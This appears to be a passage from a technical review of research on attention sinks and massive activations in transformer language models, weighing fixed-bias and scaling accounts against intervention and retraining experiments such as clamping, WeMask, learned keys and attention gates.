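Clamping random channels raised the loss by at most 0.18. Clamping the spike channels removed the attention sink in Llama but not in GPT-2 or Pythia. Li concludes that the direction of causation depends on the architecture. In Llama, which uses RMSNorm and rotates its whole queries and keys by position, the spike channels produce the sink. He argues that GPT-2 and Pythia, which use standard layer normalization, produce it in some other way.

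The evidence that these models differ is good, but the explanation is less certain. Llama-3-8B is also about 20 times as large as Pythia-410m and was trained on different data. Clamping three channels may miss others that have the same effect in the smaller models.

Clamping seems to have removed nearly all of Llama's selective attention, along with the sink, although Li describes the effect as surgical. Li's reason is that average attention from each token to itself (0.047 to 0.044) and to the previous token (0.046 to 0.040) hardly changed. But the entropy of the attention weights, which measures how evenly a token spreads its attention, rose from 1.37 to 3.84. If attention were perfectly even at all 128 positions, average entropy would be 3.88, and the BOS token and the querying token itself would each receive an average weight of 0.042. The clamped model is close to this on every measure,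 provided that Li averaged over all positions. Its loss of 14.1 is worse than the 11.8 it would get by giving every token in its vocabulary the same probability.

The results for GPT-2 also seem to conflict with those of Owen and colleagues, who zeroed its massive activations with almost no loss in performance. Li's clamping raised its perplexity from about 45 to about 4,000. Li changed these channels repeatedly and, it appears, at every token, while Owen and colleagues edited only the massive activations, and only once. Either later layers rebuild the massive activations after a single edit, or the model also relies on these channels at ordinary tokens. If the second explanation is right, the rise in perplexity is little evidence about value updates from massive-activation tokens.

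The causal relationship between attention sinks and massive activations can also differ between training and the trained model. Chen and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, argue that sinks come first in training. Many later positions attend to the sink, so their training signals accumulate at that token, and massive activations develop in response. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes their test of this idea, in which weakening the training signal through the value vectors suppressed massive activations but left the sinks in place. This is compatible with Li's result for Llama, because a sink that came first could still depend on the spike channels by the end of training.

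### Sinks as protection against mixing

A massive token might also be useful because it keeps other tokens' hidden states distinct. Each attention block averages over tokens, and repeated averaging makes their hidden states more alike. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) argues that deep models with long contexts risk mixing tokens until they become indistinguishable. Attention to a sink reduces this mixing because it leaves less attention for other tokens.

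They make the argument precise by asking how much a small change to token i before the first layer can affect token j after layer L. With $h$ for the hidden state, they derive the bound

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial h_j^{(L)}}{\partial h_i^{(0)}} \right\rVert \;\le\; C^L \sum_{\text{paths } i \to j} \bar p^{(L)} \cdots \bar p^{(1)}$$

Here C limits how much any layer can amplify a change. A path is a sequence of tokens, one per layer, along which the change can travel from i to j. Each factor $\bar p$ is the attention weight for one step, summed over heads, with a small addition if the path stays at the same token. If every head puts 0.7 of its attention on the sink, at most 0.3 is left for a step from one ordinary token to another. Three such steps reduce the effect to at most 0.3³, or 2.7 percent. The derivation gives only an upper limit, and it treats the attention weights as fixed, although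 changing a token would also change them.

The theory predicts stronger sinks in larger models and in models with longer contexts. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters on 5 billion tokens each, varying only the context length. Almost no sinks formed at 128 tokens, and many more formed at longer contexts, though the losses were similar. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads that place over 80 percent of their attention on the BOS token rises from 46 percent in the 8B model to 73 percent in the 70B model and 78 percent in the 405B model. Both trends fit the theory, but the second could also arise because larger models have more heads, which may be more specialized, so a larger share of them would be irrelevant to any given text.

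Their direct test is less convincing. They changed one word in a prompt for Gemma-7B, for example from "greatest" to "best", and measured how far the change spread through the model with and without the BOS token. It spread much further without the token, but Gemma-7B cannot predict text at all without it, so the test compares a working model with a broken one.

In another experiment, they trained some models with a BOS token always in first position and others without one. When they removed the BOS token from a model trained with it, the sink disappeared and loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56. A model trained without it formed a sink at the first ordinary token and reached a loss of 2.70. A model therefore acquires its need for the BOS token in training.

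The theory is closer to the scaling account than to the fixed-bias account, since it gives the sink a purpose that doesn't involve its value update. But the theory requires only that p is large, not that p varies with context. A head that always gave the sink 70 percent of its attention would both reduce mixing and add a constant vector.

One head that Barbero and colleagues examined, in the first layer of Gemma-7B, does respond to context. It attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the BOS token. The value update from the BOS token therefore switches on and off, but the BOS value vector is so short that the update's length changes little.

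Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, extend the idea to a whole model. They propose that the model mixes tokens broadly in the early layers, restricts mixing in the middle layers, where massive activations persist, and refines the result in the final layers. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) offers some support from diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens instead of generating text from left to right. Adding a sink token improved such a model even when the token's value vectors were zero in every layer, so the benefit could not have come from a value update.

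### Sinks without massive activations

If sinks exist to prevent mixing, it is unclear why they need massive activations. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* (ICML 2026) proposes that attention sinks reduce mixing among the other tokens, while massive activations reduce mixing between those tokens and the sink.

A head that gives most of its attention to one token copies that token's value vector into every position. With an ordinary first word, this would spread the word's meaning through the whole text. When a token has a massive activation, normalization shrinks the word-specific part of its vector to almost nothing, so heads can attend to it without spreading that meaning.

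In the paper's intervention, removing the sink token's value vector can restore the sink even when massive activations are entirely suppressed. This supports the view that massive activations and removing the vector are two ways to make the sink's value vector harmless.

Value vectors play no part in computing their own layer's attention weights, so in a trained model this effect must reach attention through later layers. A likely explanation is that, once the spikes are gone, the first token sends a long value vector to every position that attends to it. This changes those tokens' hidden states and thus their queries in the next layer, which may no longer match the sink's key. Without the value vector, the queries stay closer to normal.

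The finding is evidence against the idea that a sink exists to deliver a bias, since the sink returns even when it delivers nothing. The model may still need the bias, because its attention pattern can recover even if its accuracy does not.

### Loosening the massive token's representation

Shi and colleagues argue that the fixed direction of massive tokens makes attention too rigid, and they propose a method called WeMask to loosen it. In the layers after massive activations emerge, WeMask zeroes the channels of the massive token's attention input that have the largest learned constants in the normalization step. The table gives Qwen3-4B's average scores on five knowledge and reasoning tests after fine-tuning with or without the mask.

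| Channels masked | Mask at inference only | Mask during fine-tuning and inference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.43 | – |
| 10% | 64.91 | 64.92 |
| 30% | 64.88 | 64.73 |
| 50% | 64.74 | 64.76 |
| 70% | 64.63 | 64.88 |
| 100% | 37.89 | 62.24 |

The improvements are small. With 10 percent of channels masked at inference, accuracy on the science test ARC-Challenge rose from 86.69 to 87.54 percent. That is 10 more correct answers out of 1,172, which is within sampling error. When Shi and colleagues applied the mask to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, all five scores fell slightly, and on Qwen3-8B the results were mixed. The largest gain was on XSTest, which tests whether a model wrongly refuses harmless requests. Qwen3-4B's score there rose from 66.2 to 74.0 with 70 percent of channels masked.

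WeMask disturbs the massive token and the model does no worse, but this probably doesn't contradict the claim that the bias is indispensable. The spike channels of Qwen3-4B seem to be among those with the smallest learned constants, which WeMask spares, so the method probably leaves the bias alone. In that case, it removes much of what distinguishes one massive token from another and makes the representation more constant. Mean replacement shows that variation in the spikes doesn't matter, and WeMask would then show that most of the other channels don't matter either.

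The last row of the table better tests whether the bias is necessary. Qwen3's attention has no bias vectors of its own, so masking every channel makes the first token's key and value vectors zero. The token then adds nothing to the output, but its attention score is always 0, so it still takes up attention whenever the other tokens' scores are negative. A head can still use it to scale down the other tokens' contributions.

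Without further training, this reduces the model to near chance. After fine-tuning with the full mask, the model scores only 2.2 points below the normal one. A trained model evidently depends on what the first token supplies, but it can learn to work without it through brief fine-tuning. It may do so by turning other tokens into sinks that supply a similar bias, but Shi and colleagues did not examine this possibility.

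Losing the first token's contribution in one layer is far less harmful than losing it in all of them. In their math tests, they applied the mask at inference in only one layer. With every channel masked in that layer, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, was 20.9 percent, compared with 20.3 percent without the mask. On the harder Math500, accuracy fell from 43.0 to 38.3 percent.

*BOS Summary* (2026) changes the massive token by altering the attention mask while the model reads the prompt. Under the normal mask, the BOS token attends only to itself, so a new mask can change its state only by letting it attend to later tokens. Its value vector then depends on the prompt. The models' scores rose with this change. In Llama-3.1-8B, attention to the BOS token fell by only 2 percentage points, and the average score was 3.60 points above the best competing method. In Qwen3-VL, a model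 for images and text, attention fell by 52 points and the score gain was 1.36. These models can therefore work without a perfectly constant value vector, though the change may have left most of the vector intact.

### Direct tests of the value updates

None of these interventions changes only the value update. To change that update alone, a researcher has to intervene after the softmax, where the head's output is the sum of $p\,v_s$ from the massive token and $(1-p)\,\bar v_k$ from the others. Editing the hidden state would also change the key and therefore the attention weights.

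For mean replacement of the update, one would first record $p\,v_s$ in every head over many prompts and positions and compute its mean $\bar u$. On new texts, the head's output would then be

$$o_k = \bar u + (1-p)\,\bar v_k$$

The factor 1 − p keeps its original value, so other tokens contribute as much as before. If the update is a fixed bias, the model should perform as well as the original, even with the replacement in all layers at once. The massive tokens need to keep their own updates, because changing those could destroy the massive activations.

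This test alone would not distinguish the two accounts. Under the scaling account, the value update is unimportant, so replacing it with a mean should also do little harm. Two further tests would distinguish them, one that removes the update altogether and one that fixes 1 − p at its average while leaving the update unchanged.

| Intervention | Output of the head | Fixed-bias account predicts | Scaling account predicts |
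|---|---|---|---|
| Update set to its mean | $\bar u + (1-p)\,\bar v_k$ | Little harm | Little harm |
| Update set to zero | $(1-p)\,\bar v_k$ | Great harm | Little harm |
| Factor 1 − p set to its mean | $p\,v_s + (1-\bar p)\,\bar v_k$ | Little harm | Great harm |

For a head whose attention weight is 0.90 at half of the positions and 0.99 at the rest, the mean is 0.945. Replacing the update with its mean changes it by about 5 percent. Fixing 1 − p at 0.055 multiplies the ordinary tokens' contribution by 5.5 at some positions and nearly halves it at others. If both effects matter, both of the last two interventions will do harm, and their relative size will show which matters more. One could express the result of mean replacement as the share of the damage from zeroing that it avoids:

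$$R = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{mean}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

where L is the model's loss. A value near 1 means that the constant part of the update does nearly all the work. If zeroing does no harm in the first place, R has no meaning, and neither does a harmless mean replacement.

Swapping updates between prompts would test whether they are the same across prompts. The researcher would run two texts and insert the updates from one into the other, at the same layer, head and position. Swapping is better than using the mean because a swapped update has a realistic length, while averaging vectors that point in different directions produces an unusually short one. The texts should begin with different words and have no BOS token, since its value vector would be the same in both. Repeating the swap with updates from random positions would test whether they are the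 same across positions. As a control, the researcher could swap the updates from equally large sets of ordinary tokens, which should do much more harm.

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a test that replaces value updates with their layer mean, and none of the interventions described here swaps these updates between prompts. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* reports that moving the BOS token to position 16 produced a sink there, while another remained at the first position. This result shows where sinks form but doesn't establish whether their updates are interchangeable.

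*On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* reports two experiments on models that process sound and images as well as text. Setting the largest entry of the sink's key to zero nearly eliminated the sink and made the models worse. Doubling the component of each head's output along the sink's value vector, then rescaling the output to its original length, improved performance. The added component varies with context because it depends on the output, so this experiment doesn't test whether adding a constant vector would be enough.

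In the closest test so far, Chen and colleagues fixed the keys and values of massive tokens at their averages, with almost no harm to LLaMA2-7B. This nearly settles whether variation in the value vector matters in that model. The attention weights could still vary, so the test doesn't show whether variation in p matters or, if it does, whether it acts through the value update or through 1 − p.

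## Retraining with explicit biases, scaling factors and gates

If massive tokens serve a function, a model with another way to perform it should not need to form them. Researchers test this by building a substitute into the architecture, training a model from scratch, and checking whether massive activations still appear. Unlike interventions on a trained model, which show what the finished model depends on, retraining can show why massive activations form.

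If massive activations persist after retraining, the substitute may serve the wrong function, or training may not have made use of it. If they disappear, the substitute may have replaced them, or it may have changed training in some unrelated way that keeps activations small. These experiments also measure the size of activations rather than the value updates, so a change in the updates could go unnoticed.

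### A learned key and value in GPT-2

Mingjie Sun and colleagues tried this in 2024 with GPT-2, a 12-layer model with about 124 million parameters. They gave every head one additional key and value, written key′ and v′ here, which are learned parameters and do not depend on the text. A head can attend to this pair as if it were another token. If $o_k$ is the output of ordinary attention and $w_k$ the weight on the additional key, the new output is

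$$(1-w_k)\,o_k + w_k\,v', \qquad w_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{e^{s_k}+\sum_{j\le k}e^{a_{k,j}}}, \qquad s_k = \frac{\text{query}_k\cdot \text{key}'}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

The comparison covered three models: a standard GPT-2, one with a learned sink token in front of every training text, and one with additional keys and values in attention. Each trained for 50,000 steps on about 2 billion tokens. All three reached the same validation result, but only the model with the additional keys and values had no massive activations. Most of its attention went to the added key-value pair, even in layer 1.

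The sink token did not prevent massive activations, even though its value vector in each layer is the same for every text. A likely reason is that the sink token's keys are computed with the same weight matrices as every other token's, so it needs an unusual hidden state to stand out. The additional key, by contrast, is a free parameter in each head and needs no hidden state.

The paper gives the shared validation result as a perplexity of 3.04, but this must be a loss, because LLaMA2-7B, a model more than 50 times larger, has a perplexity of 5.47 on WikiText. A loss of 3.04 corresponds to a perplexity of about 21, which is plausible given that An and colleagues measured 27.24 on WikiText2 for a GPT-2 trained in the same way. The three losses agree to two decimals, so the perplexities are still within about 1 percent of each other.

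Mingjie Sun and colleagues also tried three other additions, none of which eliminated massive activations:

- A key and value fixed at zero. This adds 1 to the softmax denominator, an idea known as softmax-off-by-one.
- An additional entry in every query and key, learned separately for each position. This changes the scores, but the attention weights of the real tokens still sum to 1.
- A learned constant vector v′, added to the output of each head.

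The last failure is a problem for the fixed-bias account. Every head already had the vector v′, which is exactly the b in y = Wx + b, yet the model still formed massive activations.

### Did these models already have biases?

The constant vector would have added nothing if the linear layers already had bias vectors, as those of the original GPT-2 do. Neither paper states whether the retrained models had them, but a parameter count suggests that they did not. Both groups used NanoGPT, Andrej Karpathy's open reproduction of GPT-2, with its recommended settings. An and colleagues report 123.59 million parameters for their standard model. A GPT-2 without bias vectors has this many parameters if one leaves out the position embeddings and rounds the vocabulary up to 50,304 entries, as NanoGPT does. With bias vectors, the count would be 123.69 million.

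So v′ very probably supplied a constant that the standard model lacked, which makes its failure informative. Two released models with built-in biases also develop massive activations. The original GPT-2 has biases throughout, and Qwen2.5 has them in its value projection.

The missing biases also affect how to interpret the failure of the zero key and value. On the scaling account, adding them should have worked, because the output becomes $(1-w_k)\,o_k$ and a head can reduce it to nearly zero. But the zero key always has a score of 0, so the head can do this only by making the scores of all other tokens strongly negative. With 1,000 other tokens that have equal scores, each score must be about −9.9 for the zero key to receive 95 percent of the attention. A bias vector in the key projection would let the model lower all these scores together, which would make the zero key equivalent to a learned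 key with a value of zero. Without that bias, the model has to build the offset into every ordinary key.

The failure is therefore only weak evidence against the scaling account. In Gu and colleagues' small models, a learned key with a zero value did replace the first token as the sink.

### Separating bias from scaling

The additional key and value that worked in GPT-2 add a bias, $w_k v'$, and multiply the ordinary output by a scaling factor, $1-w_k$. An and colleagues designed five variants of GPT-2 to separate these two effects. They write the variants as matrix formulas, which reduce to the following outputs.

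| Variant | Output of a head | Massive activations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard attention | $o_k$ | Yes |
| Fixed bias | $o_k + v'$ | Yes |
| Context-aware bias | $o_k + w_k\,v'$ | Yes |
| Attention bias | $(1-w_k)\,o_k + w_k\,v'$ | No |
| Context-aware scaling factor | $S(x_k)\,o_k$ | No |

The attention bias, the design from 2024, differs from the context-aware bias only in the factor $1-w_k$, which determines whether massive activations form. The context-aware scaling factor S is a learned function of the input and adds no vector. An and colleagues do not give its exact form, but it adds 0.11 million parameters to the model. A linear map from the 768-entry hidden state to one number per head, for 12 heads in 12 layers, has 110,592 weights, so S is probably a single number for each head.

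An and colleagues trained each variant for 50,000 steps on about 2 billion tokens and plotted the three largest activations in every layer. They conclude that massive activations act as context-aware scaling factors, not as either kind of bias.

Massive activations did not form in GPT-2 with sigmoid attention, which turns each score into a number between 0 and 1 without forcing the weights to sum to 1. They were also absent from a 120-million-parameter version of TinyLLaMA with the scaling factor. This extends the result to a Llama-style model, though a very small one.

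An and colleagues build on the usual explanation for sinks. At tokens that need little from the context, such as punctuation marks, a head can keep its output close to zero only by putting nearly all its attention on tokens with negligible value vectors. For one token to receive 99 percent of the attention against 1,000 others with equal scores, its score must be about 11.5 higher than theirs. They argue that layer normalization limits the range of the inputs a head uses to compute these scores, and that earlier feed-forward blocks compensate by producing extreme activations. An explicit factor S near zero also keeps the output close to zero, without requiring any gap in scores.

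The model with the scaling factor trained faster at first than the standard model and reached a similar final loss, with a perplexity of 26.95 on WikiText2 against 27.24. The scaling factor made a larger difference when the models were compressed. Storing the weights in 8 bits raised perplexity to 93.44 in the standard model and 29.22 in the scaled one. Removing the smallest half of the weights raised it to 7,236 in the standard model and 39 in the scaled one.

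### The best reply for the fixed-bias account

In these experiments, massive tokens still form when attention is given a constant term, and a scaling factor prevents them without adding one. The lack of a constant term therefore can't be the only reason they form.

But massive tokens could provide both a bias and a scaling factor. In the variant with a fixed bias, v′ may have taken over the constant part of the output, while massive tokens still formed because the heads needed scaling. If so, the value updates from massive tokens would be shorter or less uniform than in the standard model. Neither group measured this, though comparing the two trained models would test it.

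The constant may also have begun as a side effect of scaling, and later layers may then have learned to rely on the constant. That would fit the finding that removing the sink's value vector damages Llama-3.1-8B.

Some evidence from vision models supports the reply. Darcet and colleagues trained vision transformers with register tokens, learned tokens added to the image patches. In the largest of these models, Mingjie Sun and colleagues found massive activations in only one register, which also receives most of the attention from the summary token in the last layer. At the output of every layer, they replaced the features of all registers with averages over 10,000 images. ImageNet accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points in the four model sizes tested and stayed at 87.0 percent in the largest.

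This is a stronger form of mean replacement than their test on language models, because it fixes the registers' whole hidden states and therefore their keys and values. Variation in the value vectors evidently doesn't matter in these models. But attention to the registers could still vary from patch to patch, so the result is equally compatible with the scaling account.

### Gates in larger models

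The GPT-2 experiments used a small model and little training data. Shangwen Sun and colleagues tested similar ideas in a Llama-style model with 7 billion parameters, changing one part of the design at a time. They report 100 billion training tokens, but the settings they list, 5,000 steps of 2 million tokens each, amount to 10 billion.

They report the largest activation and the sink ratio, which is the share of heads in which some token in the first half of a 64-token sequence receives an average attention weight above 0.3.

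The most informative changes are gates, which multiply the output of attention by numbers between 0 and 1. A conditional gate computes these numbers from the current hidden state, while an unconditional gate uses learned constants. Intermediate gates depend only on a token's position or its embedding, neither of which carries information about the context.

| Gate | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
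|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Conditional, one per channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Conditional, one per head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Conditional, one per token | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
| Unconditional, one per channel | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
| Based on position | 10.1 | 41.1% | 1,755 |
| Based on token embedding | 10.0 | 31.1% | 1,966 |

Shangwen Sun and colleagues report no repeated runs, but their other experiments give an idea of how much the numbers vary. When only the learning rate, weight decay, optimizer settings or length of training changed, the largest activation ranged from 1,447 to 12,275. The fall to 1,922 with an unconditional gate is within this range, so the gate may have had little to do with it. With conditional gates, the largest activation fell to around 200, far below the range.

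The results agree with those of An and colleagues on a much larger scale. Scaling prevents massive activations only if it depends on context. Eliminating attention sinks as well requires a separate gate for each head, because a single gate per token scales all heads together.

These gates also count against the idea that the model needs a bias from attention. A gate multiplies everything a head adds, including any constant value update, so it adds no new source of constants. The model with a gate per channel still had slightly lower perplexity than the one without gates.

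The idea for the gates came from *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu and colleagues, 2025). *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) summarizes its results for a 15-billion-parameter model. Giving each head its own gate reduced average attention to the first token from 46.7 to 4.8 percent, and the average largest activation from about 1,053 to about 94. When all heads shared one gate, activations also shrank, but the first token still received 30.1 percent of the attention. Two groups have thus found that a shared gate suppresses massive activations but leaves many sinks.

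Rizwan and colleagues then trained four models of their own, each with about one million parameters:

- standard softmax attention;
- softmax attention with a gate on each channel;
- a hybrid in which three of every four layers replace softmax attention with a recurrent memory of fixed size, and the fourth uses gated attention;
- the same hybrid with learned weights for combining the outputs of earlier layers.

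At this size, the gate did not reproduce the effect that Qiu and colleagues found. The models are thousands of times smaller than those in the other gating experiments, so this is weak evidence about gates in large models. The more interesting result is that changing only the training objective, with the same architecture, removed almost all of the sink. Softmax makes sinks useful, but apparently only if the task often leaves heads with nothing to contribute.

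### Sinks without massive activations

A sink scales down the contribution of other tokens just by receiving attention. Shangwen Sun and colleagues changed the normalization of their 7B model to test whether a sink needs massive activations to do this.

| Normalization | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before each block | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Before and after each block ("sandwich") | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
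| Sandwich, input normalized for queries and keys only | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

With sandwich normalization, a block can no longer add arbitrarily large values to the hidden state. DynamicTanh replaces normalization with a function that squeezes each entry separately into a fixed range, so a huge entry cannot shrink the others. In all three modified models, the largest activation fell sharply, while the number of heads with sinks stayed about the same or rose.

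The 92 doesn't count as massive. The 520 under sandwich normalization still might, but the definition also depends on the median, which the paper doesn't give.

These results show that sinks can scale the output of attention without massive activations, so the need for scaling alone cannot explain why massive activations form. In a standard model, massive activations cause the collapse under normalization that makes the sink's value vector short and nearly constant. Removing these activations did not raise perplexity, which suggests that the model does not need the constant vector.

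The fixed-bias account could still hold if the sink in the modified models has a nearly constant value vector for some other reason. Shangwen Sun and colleagues found that the model with DynamicTanh still uses the first token as a stable reference point, but they did not report how much that token's value vector varies. If it varies widely between first words, these models work without a constant value vector. If it is as uniform as in LLaMA2-7B, they produce the constant in another way, which would suggest that it is useful.

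The variant that normalizes the input for queries and keys only has small activations. Shangwen Sun and colleagues take this as confirmation that massive activations serve mainly to influence queries and keys. But the variant removes normalization only for the values, so an activation of several thousand would enter the value matrix at full size. It could then give the sink an enormous value vector, which every token attending to the sink would receive. A more natural reading is that massive activations form only where normalization keeps them out of the value update.

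Sinks can also weaken while massive activations grow. When Shangwen Sun and colleagues computed the training loss only at positions from 1,024 to 4,096, the sink ratio fell to 13.0 percent and the largest activation rose to 38,470. They conclude that sinks mainly help the model with predictions from a short context, because attention to the first token reduces the influence of distant ones. However, they measured the sink ratio on sequences of 64 tokens, and these models were never trained to predict at such early positions, so the low ratio might not hold at the lengths they were trained for.

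### Which remedies carry over to other models

The learned key and value from 2024 work reliably in GPT-2. Owen and colleagues reproduced the effect with 50 billion training tokens, and An and colleagues used the same key and value as the attention bias in their experiments. But Owen and colleagues also found a drawback that was not visible in the validation loss: throughout training, the modified GPT-2 scored lower than the standard one on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning.

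The same addition failed in a Llama-style model with one billion parameters. The table gives its results after training on 100 billion tokens. Target variance rescaling (TVR) keeps the spread of the weights near a set value during training. Accuracy is the average over several reasoning and question-answering tests.

| Change | Largest activation | Median | Ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
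| None | 1,416 | 0.8 | 1,770 | 50.3% |
| Learned key and value | 1,512 | 3.1 | 488 | 49.6% |
| DynamicTanh | 47 | 1.8 | 26 | 49.9% |
| TVR | 235 | 0.2 | 1,175 | 52.5% |
| Learned key and value, with TVR | 158 | 0.7 | 226 | 52.0% |
| DynamicTanh with TVR | 45 | 1.3 | 35 | 50.3% |

Owen and colleagues count the learned key and value as a failure because the largest activation did not shrink. Their strict rule counts an activation as massive only if it is at least 1,000 times the median. By that rule, the model seems to have no massive activations left, provided that the largest and median values come from the same layer. But the ratio fell only because ordinary activations grew almost fourfold, which was not the aim of the method.

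The failure is a problem for both accounts, since the learned key and value provide both a bias and a scaling factor. Attention patterns suggest that the model only partly used them. Attention went to the additional key from layer 3 to layer 6, but returned to the BOS token in later layers. The BOS token was present in every training text and could already serve as a sink, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the GPT-2 models of Owen and colleagues also had a BOS token.

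Scaling factors and gates have been more successful than additional keys in Llama-style models. The scaling factor worked in TinyLLaMA, and conditional gates worked at 7 billion parameters. This may be partly because a gate acts on a head's output regardless of what the head attends to, while an additional key has to compete with existing sinks for attention. However, the comparison is indirect because different groups trained these models on different data.

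TVR reduced the largest activation to a sixth and improved accuracy without giving the model a bias or a scaling factor. Smaller activations after retraining therefore do not prove that the model received a substitute for whatever massive tokens do. Attention remained concentrated on a few tokens in all of these Llama-style models, including the models whose massive activations had disappeared.

### How massive activations grow during training

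The effect of TVR is easier to understand given what controls the size of massive activations. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* traces them through the training of a model with 51 million parameters and through the released checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open models. They grow, peak and often decline. The researchers explain the growth and the peak as a balance between the training loss, which drives growth, and weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks all weights slightly at every step.

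Let w be the weights that write into one channel of the hidden state, and $g_w$ the gradient of the loss with respect to them. The loss pushes these weights to grow at the relative rate

$$G = \frac{-\langle w, g_w\rangle}{\lVert w\rVert^2}$$

and the channel grows as long as G exceeds the weight decay coefficient λ. In Pythia, λ is 0.01, but the measured value of G for large channels is only about 0.0001. These channels survive because the AdamW optimizer divides each gradient by its typical recent size, which amplifies gradients that are small but persistent. After this correction, G exceeds λ.

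The researchers tested the role of weight decay by continuing one training run from a point near the peak. They tracked the median activation at the sink token, a measure of its overall scale. The median fell by 11 percent with weight decay at a constant learning rate, but kept rising without weight decay. When they varied the weight decay coefficient λ, the peak size of the massive activation was roughly proportional to $\lambda^{-1/2}$, so quadrupling λ roughly halves the peak.

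The 7B experiments of Shangwen Sun and colleagues are consistent with this. Without weight decay, the largest activation reached 12,275, more than three times its normal size, but the sink ratio fell to 33.8 percent. When they doubled the training budget, the largest activation halved to 1,848, while the sink ratio rose to 63.3 percent. The size of massive activations therefore does not reliably indicate how much a model uses its sinks.

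Which channels develop spikes is largely a matter of chance. Three Pythia models with 410 million parameters, identical except for the random seed, had no channel in common among their three largest. In the model that the researchers followed closely, the final three were already the largest after about 4,000 of 143,000 training steps. The value matrices must adapt to whichever channels develop spikes.

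Other measurements in the paper support Chen and Yao's idea that massive activations are a response to the gradients that accumulate at the sink. Normalization weakens these gradients in proportion to the size of the sink's hidden state. The researchers zeroed large channels one at a time and found that the gradient multiplied by the root mean square of the hidden state stayed between 0.89 and 0.95, whether or not the channel was the massive one. The weakening therefore depends on the size of the whole vector, to which the massive activation contributes along with other large channels.

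This offers another explanation for the results in GPT-2. A fixed or context-aware bias leaves ordinary attention summing to 1 over the real tokens, so the first token presumably remains a sink and continues to accumulate gradients. A learned key and value inside the softmax move attention to parameters that have no hidden state to grow. A scaling factor reduces the need for a sink. On this view, sinks form because heads need a way to scale their output, and activations become massive because gradients accumulate at the sinks. The constant value update would be a consequence of the second process, not a cause of either.

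### Scaling terms in released models

Some recent models include explicit scaling. In GPT-OSS, as Fu and colleagues describe it, the softmax denominator contains an additional learned term:

$$p_{k,i} = \frac{e^{a_{k,i}}}{e^{b} + \sum_{j\le k} e^{a_{k,j}}}$$

Adding a learned term exp(b) to the softmax denominator is equivalent to adding a key that has a value of zero and the same score b for every query. The weights of the real tokens can then sum to less than 1, so a head can reduce its output without attending to a massive token. Because the extra key's value is zero, it only scales the output and adds no vector to it. This improves on softmax-off-by-one, where b is always 0, because training can adjust how much weight the extra key takes from the real tokens.

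Qwen3-Next instead gates the output of each head. According to Rizwan and colleagues, Kimi K3 combines 24 layers of gated attention with 69 layers that have a fixed-size memory and no softmax over tokens.

Developers may have adopted these designs for practical reasons that have little to do with either account. Models without extreme activations are easier to compress, and gates also seem to help with long texts. Qiu and colleagues found that a model extended to 128,000 tokens scored 58.8 with gates and 31.7 without them on RULER, a test of long-context retrieval. Rizwan and colleagues note that the Kimi K3 technical report gives benchmark scores but no measurements of attention sinks or of the largest activations, so it is unknown whether massive tokens still supply any value update in such a model.

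## What information massive tokens carry

A constant vector contains no information about a text by itself, but a head can convey information by adding the vector to some tokens and not to others, because later layers can then distinguish the two groups. Information could therefore be in the massive token's hidden state, in the value vector that other tokens receive from it, or in how much of that vector each token receives.

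Suppose that, in one head, words inside quotation marks place 95 percent of their attention on a massive token, while all other words place 20 percent on it. The quoted words then receive $0.95\,v_s$ from the token, and the others receive $0.20\,v_s$. A later layer can identify the quoted words by their larger component along $v_s$. The massive token's hidden state need not contain anything about quotations, because the difference comes from the queries of the receiving words.

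Under the fixed-bias account, the update is nearly the same at every position, so it cannot mark some tokens as different from others.

A sink with a short value vector also marks other tokens only weakly. If the first token's value vector in Llama-3.1-8B is 0.08 times as long as an ordinary one, as estimated, the two groups would differ along $v_s$ by only 0.06 times the length of an ordinary value vector. The output would change far more because the ordinary tokens' share of the attention would fall from 80 percent in one group to 5 percent in the other. A sink that marks other tokens effectively should therefore have a long value vector.

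### What the first token can encode

Because of the causal mask, the first token can encode only its own identity. If that token is always the BOS token, it carries no information about the text. Otherwise, it carries at most 15 bits with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

Massive activations don't erase the word's identity from the hidden state. In LLaMA2-7B, the spikes occupy two channels, and the other 4,094 can still hold information about the word. In the earlier example, normalization shrinks the values in those 4,094 channels about 230-fold, so attention and feed-forward blocks can barely use them until the step-down block removes the spikes.

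Training without a BOS token favors preserving this information, because the model must predict the second token from the first token's final hidden state. "San" and "The" call for different predictions, and the first position can't recover the word from any other token. If the model predicts well there, the word's identity must have survived the plateau. Chen and colleagues found that massive tokens become as variable as ordinary ones right after the step-down block, which is consistent with this, although imperfect cancellation of the spikes would also add variation.

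Less is known about how much of the word's identity reaches other tokens. Ruscio and colleagues found that some of it does in the two early heads they studied in Qwen-2.5-3B, but their results don't show how large this effect is compared with the constant part.

### Does the model copy a token's meaning first?

Mingjie Sun and colleagues suggest why a model might store biases in these tokens and layers. Every position can attend to the starting token, so a bias stored there is always available. Delimiters have little meaning, so overwriting them loses little information. Massive activations may appear only after a few layers because the model must first process a token's meaning and copy it to other positions through attention.

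The main text of the paper includes no tests of these ideas. The argument that little is lost when a token becomes massive fits delimiters better than first tokens, since nearly every word in the vocabulary becomes massive in first position, including words with plenty of meaning.

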